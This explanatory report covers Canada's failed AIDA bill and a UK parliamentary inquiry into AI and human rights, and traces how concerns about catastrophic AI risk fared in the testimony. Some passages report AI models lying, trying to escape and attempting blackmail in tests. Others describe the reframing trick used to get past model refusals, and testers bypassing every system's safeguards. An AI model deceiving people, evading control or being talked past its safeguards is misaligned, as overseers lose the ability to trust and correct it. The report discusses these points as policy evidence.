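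By its second brief, AIGS Canada had moved a long way towards compromise. It called the amendments a significant improvement and preferred the minister's updatable schedule to its own fixed tiers. Its other four requests were to end the exemptions, let the commissioner make regulations under parliamentary oversight, make the list of regulated businesses easier to update, and identify the person legally liable in each company. The five requests did not include the moratorium or the computing thresholds, but AIGS Canada still wanted to ban the worst misuses of open-source AI. The brief no longer mentioned catastrophe and read largely like a submission on administrative law, though the covering letter warned about the race to build smarter-than-human AI.

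### The same changes for different reasons

Both sides wanted a regulator with more distance from the industry department. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2022), a research centre at McGill University, asked for the commissioner to be an independent agent of Parliament. Jim Balsillie of the Centre for Digital Rights objected that the department was promoting and funding the industry it would regulate, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. AIGS Canada accepted that this was a conflict of interest, but its first brief proposed keeping the commission in the department because of the department's links with the technology sector. It worried more that cabinet approval would be too slow for AI. A regulator designed only for speed might not have satisfied people who wanted protection from political and commercial pressure.

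They also agreed that AI could harm groups as well as individuals. Ignacio Cofone, a law professor at McGill, wanted the definition of harm to include harm to groups and to dignity. Cofone explained that an applicant rejected by a biased hiring program can rarely prove that bias was the reason, but a pattern across a group is easier to see. In support, Cofone cited both the human-rights groups' Toronto Declaration and FLI's Asilomar principles. Balsillie complained that the bill neglected groups and communities, and gave election disinformation as an example.

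The definition of harm mattered less to existential-risk organizations. A pandemic physically harms many individuals, so even the original wording would cover it. AIGS Canada therefore put collective risk in its proposed preamble and did not ask to change the definition. Hadfield, a legal scholar at the University of Toronto, connected the two concerns by asking for action on systemic harms and a registry of large models, which Bengio also wanted.

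Catherine Régis, a law professor at the Université de Montréal, asked that companies assess the effects of high-impact systems on human rights. Bengio wanted developers to demonstrate safety and security. A single assessment could cover both requests only if the law specified them.

The main disagreement was over whether to pass the bill. Balsillie and the groups in OpenMedia's statement wanted to split AIDA from Bill C-27 and start again with public consultation. Balsillie also criticized government funding for "champions of AIDA such as Professor Bengio". AIGS Canada would have agreed to a split if there had been time, but thought AI was advancing too quickly. Bengio said an imperfect law was better than none. One committee member answered that Parliament might not return to the subject for five to ten years. In that case, any gap in the bill would last, and regulations could fill it only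 where the act authorized them.

### How the bill died

The committee held 34 meetings on Bill C-27 between September 2023 and September 2024, according to the Parliament of Canada's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022). It began examining the bill clause by clause in April 2024, starting with privacy. One amendment would have added a statement to the privacy act that AI should respect international human-rights law. According to a transcript on openparliament.ca, a government official objected that the wording strayed into regulating AI.

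Bill C-27 was still in committee on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau prorogued Parliament, ending the session and all pending government bills. The committee never voted on the minister's AIDA amendments, and Parliament had not decided whether to accept the case about catastrophic risk or the rights groups' criticism.

### What returned by 2026

Witnesses raised catastrophic risk again in parliamentary testimony, more openly than before. Gabriel Alfour, who helped found the campaign group ControlAI, told the House of Commons ethics committee that extinction from superintelligent AI was the most urgent danger. Another witness, Connor Leahy, asked Canada to prevent the development of superintelligence on its soil, according to the House of Commons transcript. Witnesses had less reason to turn their fears into proposed legislative text because there was no bill to amend.

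Bengio returned to the industry committee in March 2026 and received most of the questions, according to *Setting Canada's AI Policy Priorities* (Geist, 2026). When a member asked how to make the public take the risks more seriously, Bengio recommended better general education (transcript, openparliament.ca).

AIGS Canada's founder, Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, testified again in January 2026. A member recalled his four requests from two years earlier: a central AI agency, investment in safety and governance, international cooperation and a national conversation about AI. Tessari L'Allié saw only "baby steps", including the creation of the Canadian AI Safety Institute, according to openparliament.ca.

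The government also consulted the public on a new national AI strategy in October 2025. The Law Commission of Ontario (2025) asked it to commit to a law on the use of AI by federal agencies, which AIDA had exempted, with public registers and explicit protection of human rights. The resulting strategy, AI for All, doubles the safety institute's budget, according to evidence to the House of Commons. The larger budget could pay for tests of dangerous capabilities, but it does not oblige companies to submit models or delay their release.

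The government's next bill, C-36, revives the privacy reforms of Bill C-27 and regulates automated decisions, but leaves out AIDA, according to the AI Governance Tracker's *Timeline*. The bill was at second reading in August 2026, according to the Parliament of Canada's *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act*.

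## The UK Parliament's inquiry into human rights and AI, 2025 to 2026

The Joint Committee on Human Rights opened an inquiry into AI in July 2025, when British parliamentarians had been promised an AI bill but, unlike Canada's, had none to amend. In its report of September 2026, the committee recommended prohibiting the development of AI that could evade human control. None of the other six consultations had produced such a recommendation. Existential-risk organizations were only partly responsible for it, because members of the committee were already worried about the danger and its new chair was promoting a bill to ban superintelligence. The government missed its November deadline for responding to the report.

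### The committee and its questions

The Joint Committee has 12 members, six from the House of Commons and six from the House of Lords. It examines human-rights questions in the United Kingdom, apart from individual cases. It can demand documents and call witnesses, but it cannot change the law. The government has two months to respond to its reports and can reject every recommendation. Lord Alton, a peer who belongs to no party, chaired the evidence sessions on AI between October 2025 and February 2026. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, has since become chair.

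The committee wanted to know whether existing law was enough to protect human rights from AI. Its main interests were privacy, discrimination and remedies, according to Computer Weekly's *UK’s ‘deregulatory’ AI approach won’t protect human rights*. The right to life, which offers the best legal basis for an argument about catastrophe, was not among them.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' final report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), records more than 70 pieces of written evidence and ten sessions of oral evidence. It is unclear whether the written evidence includes anything from ControlAI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience or PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. The report ends with a list of the evidence the committee published.

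ControlAI was also trying to persuade Parliament in other ways. Its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence because of the risk of extinction. According to Westminster Brief, a member of the House of Lords thanked ControlAI in January 2026 for helping to prepare a speech that called superintelligence the most pressing issue facing humanity. Such help does not count as evidence to an inquiry, so it does not appear in a committee's records.

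### What rights groups wanted

Rights groups concentrated on systems that people already use. Privacy International (2025) wrote that in more than 30 years it had never seen a technology deployed in the UK with "this level of abandon". It complained that for nearly a decade the government had missed chances to create laws setting out who may use an AI tool and for what purpose. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, in *Innovation thrives when rights come first* (2025), called on the government to close gaps in regulation and speed up ratification of the Council of Europe's AI treaty.

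The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, took part in a session on 29 October 2025. According to the UK Parliament transcript, a witness that day criticized the government's plans for an AI bill, which ministers had reportedly said would deal with "tomorrow's models, not today's". The witness objected that such a narrow law would do little about systems such as ChatGPT, and added that the government had no comprehensive plan for the current risks in its own International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio.

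Existential-risk organizations would see that narrow scope differently, because it covers the models they worry about most. In July 2024 the government promised requirements for developers of "the most powerful artificial intelligence models". A law limited to those models would leave out benefits algorithms and face-recognition cameras. One bill could cover all of these, but a wider bill involves more departments and gives more companies a reason to oppose it. Two years after the promise, the government had introduced neither a narrow bill nor a wider one.

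### Yampolskiy and Mollick

Lord Alton raised existential risk before any witness known for studying it had appeared. At the end of October, Alton (2025) reported that he had quoted warnings by Stephen Hawking and Geoffrey Hinton about AI's "existential threats" while chairing the inquiry that week. On 17 December, he again quoted Hawking, who had predicted that AI would redesign itself ever faster and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete.

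The Joint Committee on Human Rights had invited two American academics that day. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, works on whether people can control advanced AI. Ethan Mollick, of the Wharton business school, studies AI's effects on work and education. The committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025) records their full exchange with members.

Yampolskiy began by telling members that they had to separate existential risks from "mundane issues" such as privacy and algorithmic bias. Both issues were among the inquiry's three priorities, but no member objected.

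Baroness Lawrence asked whether technology companies could regulate themselves, and both witnesses said no. Mollick cited the profit motive and the difficulty of foreseeing what a general-purpose technology will do. He said the people behind ChatGPT had told him they had no idea it would disrupt education. Yampolskiy thought that even well-meaning executives would fail, because no company had published so much as a rigorous blog post on how it would control a superintelligent system. He said that existing models had lied, tried to escape and attempted blackmail in tests, and that companies typically reported the problems and released the models anyway.

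Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP, had received an unsolicited copy of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that argues against building superintelligence. He then linked the subject to human rights, calling the right to life the most fundamental of them, and asked the witnesses to rate their worry about superintelligent AI from one to ten. Yampolskiy answered "Eleven", and Mollick chose four or five.

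The Future of Life Institute and the Global Priorities Institute had not made that connection in their submissions to the UN. Whoever posted the book probably did more to get extinction discussed as a human-rights question than a written submission would have. But Swayne next asked whether to build a bunker, and neither witness explained what the right to life requires of a government when private companies create the danger.

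The two professors disagreed more about regulation than about the danger. Yampolskiy cited prediction markets that expected AI to match human abilities between 2027 and 2030, and thought a figure of about 90% was reasonable. He thought superintelligence would probably follow soon after, once AI was improving itself. He argued that nobody could plan for what such a system might do, because the gap in understanding between it and the cleverest humans would be like the gap between humans and squirrels.

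Lord Murray asked how anyone could stop it. Yampolskiy admitted that no single tool would work. He suggested encouraging companies to build narrow systems, such as the one that predicts protein shapes, and identifying dangerous research by its training data. A general superintelligence would need nearly all the data available, whereas a biology system might need only DNA. An inspector could check this without predicting what a model will be able to do. But ordinary chatbots also learn from enormous and varied collections of text, so the test would flag many everyday products. Yampolskiy accepted that these measures would at best delay the problem.

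Mollick wanted regulators who stay close to the latest technology and step in quickly when a harm appears. He argued that nobody can list the harms in advance and that trying to can make them worse. He also said experts had badly underestimated AI's progress. In 2022 the best forecasters put the chance of an AI system winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and insiders put it at 8%. Two companies' systems won gold in 2025.

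That example partly undermines Mollick's proposal. If experts underestimate progress this badly, even a fast regulator may be too late, and a quick response helps only if people survive the harm. Mollick said he could not dismiss the possibility of a massively destructive superintelligence, and asked members not to let his five discourage them from listening to "the 11s".

Mollick's final recommendations were a fast-moving policy body and public investment in useful AI, such as tutoring systems. In his, Yampolskiy asked the committee to declare uncontrolled general superintelligence a national security threat, because it could kill people, and to ban its development in Britain. Under his proposal, researchers could resume work if someone found a way to control it indefinitely.

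Calling superintelligence a security threat might get ministers' attention sooner than arguing about rights would. But governments like to keep security matters secret and outside human-rights agreements, as the security exemption in the Council of Europe's treaty shows. A ban on private laboratories could still allow a secret government project to continue.

Alton called the evidence a wake-up call. He was struck by the comparison with chemical weapons, which states had agreed to ban because it was in no one's interest to use them. But he also wanted to "disentangle" existential anxiety from AI's benefits.

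### LawZero's evidence

On 14 January 2026 the committee heard from Iulian Serban, senior director of research and development at LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded to build safer AI. Serban appeared with the heads of a British AI company and a consultancy on responsible AI. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026) for that day shows a different approach from Yampolskiy's.

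Serban warned that current systems, if left unchecked, could have "catastrophic consequences", including loss of life "which we may already be seeing now". He divided the risks into four groups: deliberate misuse, such as making weapons; unintended behaviour, such as lying; leaks of private data; and unhealthy emotional bonds between people and chatbots, which might lead to self-harm or suicide. He wanted the same safeguards to deal with all four.

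This was easier for a human-rights committee to use, since a person whose data has leaked or a family that has lost a child can claim a remedy. The Simon Institute had grouped present and future harms in a similar way in its 2023 submission to the UN. But present harms took up almost all the committee's discussion, and no member returned to the subject of catastrophe. Members asked about racial bias in health care, sexualized images made with the chatbot Grok, and a police chief who had relied on an AI system's account of a football match that never took place.

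Serban was most persuasive on why existing safeguards fail, comparing the work of fixing them to patching a leaking roof of infinite size with tape. If a model explains how to build a bomb, its developer adds a rule against answering that question. Users then ask for a film scene in which a character builds a bomb, with the exact chemicals. The developer blocks that too, and users find another wording.

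Serban asked for independent auditors with full access to models, training data and companies' internal decisions, and for protection for whistleblowers. He described a leading engineer at one company whose boss had ordered a model released within a week although it was failing its tests. Serban did not name the company, so outsiders cannot check the story. When Baroness Kennedy doubted that there were enough qualified auditors, he was certain there were enough to start with the large companies. Lord Murray asked what the penalties should be, and Serban did not know.

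LawZero had some stake in the outcome. Its first product was to be a safeguard that other companies could add to their models, and it planned to build an advanced system of its own later. Serban did not ask for a ban on superintelligence. Depending on the wording, such a ban might also have covered LawZero's work.

### The minister's answers

Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, appeared before the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 25 February, after executives from Meta and Microsoft. Judging by the committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026) for his session, no member asked him about existential risk by name. He raised the subject himself to play it down.

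Asked about international cooperation, Narayan praised Britain's leadership in holding the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, but called the summit an "insular, elite conversation" in which about 250 people discussed "super long-term risk" and AI's opportunities. By contrast, he said, 250,000 people had attended a recent summit in India, where governments had talked about child safety and violence against women. He considered this change helpful and closer to people's lived experience.

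Attendance at a summit has no bearing on whether a danger is real. The description "super long-term" also conflicts with evidence the committee had heard ten weeks earlier, when Yampolskiy suggested that AI might match human abilities as early as 2027. No member raised that date with the minister.

Members made more progress on checks before release. Baroness Chakrabarti observed that Britain approves medicines in advance but has no similar system for AI. Narayan replied that AI was more like the internet than a medicine, and that regulators mostly check compliance with the law after a product is released. He relied heavily on the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models before release. He did not dispute Chakrabarti's statement that none of the three regulators that had appeared before the committee could stop a new AI product from being used.

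Chi Onwurah, an MP from outside the committee, raised the institute's report of December 2025, in which testers had got round the safeguards of every system they tried. She asked Narayan whether he was confident that Britain could cope and whether the institute should have legal powers. Narayan said he would never be so complacent as to claim deep confidence. But he saw no reason to change the institute's design, since he believed no other body had such good access to unreleased models. He promised to keep the question under review.

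Good access to companies' models is a weak argument against legal powers, since the companies grant it voluntarily. A company could cooperate for years and then refuse to hand over a model that worried its own staff.

The minister, Narayan, saw no significant obstacle to ratifying the Council of Europe's treaty, although he said the work was extensive and could not say how far the treaty would apply to private companies. A vote in the House of Lords then ended the session. Onwurah and Alton each had a question left, which Narayan agreed to answer in writing.

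| Matter | Minister, February 2026 | Committee, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Checks before release | Testing by the AI Security Institute, with most regulation after release | Prior approval for high-risk systems |
| Regulators | Existing regulators, each in its own field | A single independent AI regulator with power to punish companies |
| Council of Europe treaty | No major obstacle, but no date for ratification | An AI bill that gives it full effect |
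| Developers | Subject to existing laws | Duties to prevent unacceptable risks when designing a system |
| AI that escapes control | Not asked about by name | Development prohibited |

### The committee's report

In its report, published on 14 September 2026, the committee concluded that existing law does not adequately protect people from AI and called for a dedicated AI bill. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 recommendations in the report's 233 paragraphs.

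The committee wrote that a prohibition on uses such as subliminal techniques and guessing people's emotions would extend to very powerful systems, such as artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, which risk widespread and very serious harm, "including the capacity to evade effective human control". It would apply to developing these systems as well as providing them. Canada's minister and the Council of Europe's negotiators had largely left development out of their rules.

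Under this wording, a company could accept that it was building artificial general intelligence but deny that its system risked serious harm. Nobody yet has a reliable test for whether a future model could evade control, so the regulator would have to decide how much doubt was enough to stop a project. The committee also wanted a public consultation on the exact list of prohibitions, where companies could argue for removing this one.

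Few readers may notice it, because the report's summary mentions only "the most dangerous uses of AI" and concentrates on equality, privacy and remedies. The report's chapter on human rights gives those three topics their own headings and groups the rest under "Other rights". The Joint Committee on Human Rights' press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), gives subliminal techniques and the misuse of profiling or biometric data as examples of what to ban, and does not mention superintelligence.

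The recommendation is close to what Yampolskiy had requested nine months earlier. On the four-step scale, it counts as an idea that several parties asked for, because support for a ban had spread well beyond the inquiry. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported on 8 September that both Britain and the United States had bills to ban superintelligence. The British bill was Sobel's. The committee agreed its report on 9 September, at a meeting that Alton chaired.

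Sobel is therefore a more likely source for the prohibition than any witness. He had heard Serban's evidence in January and called Serban's introduction "absolutely fantastic". ControlAI was campaigning for the same ban and may have influenced members privately, but nothing in the published sessions shows that it did. The prohibition kept much of its original rationale, unlike most of the ideas that survived the other consultations. The committee referred to widespread harm and loss of control, though it justified the ban by the risks to human rights rather than the possibility of extinction.

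The government's response was due on 14 November. Three days later, Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) complained that none had appeared. The letter identified equality, privacy and remedies as the committee's main principles and did not mention superintelligence.

More than 70 MPs and peers had already asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's ban, and the government had said it was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The government could still accept the committee's proposals for a regulator or for approval before release, and either would help reduce catastrophic risk if it covered the most advanced models.

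The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has no special responsibility for human rights, went into more detail on those models in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. The report has separate sections on legal powers to inspect models, controls on training and on companies' internal use of AI, the power to stop a system, and stronger safeguards for irreversible releases. It starts from economic growth and public trust, and covers digital rights in a separate chapter.
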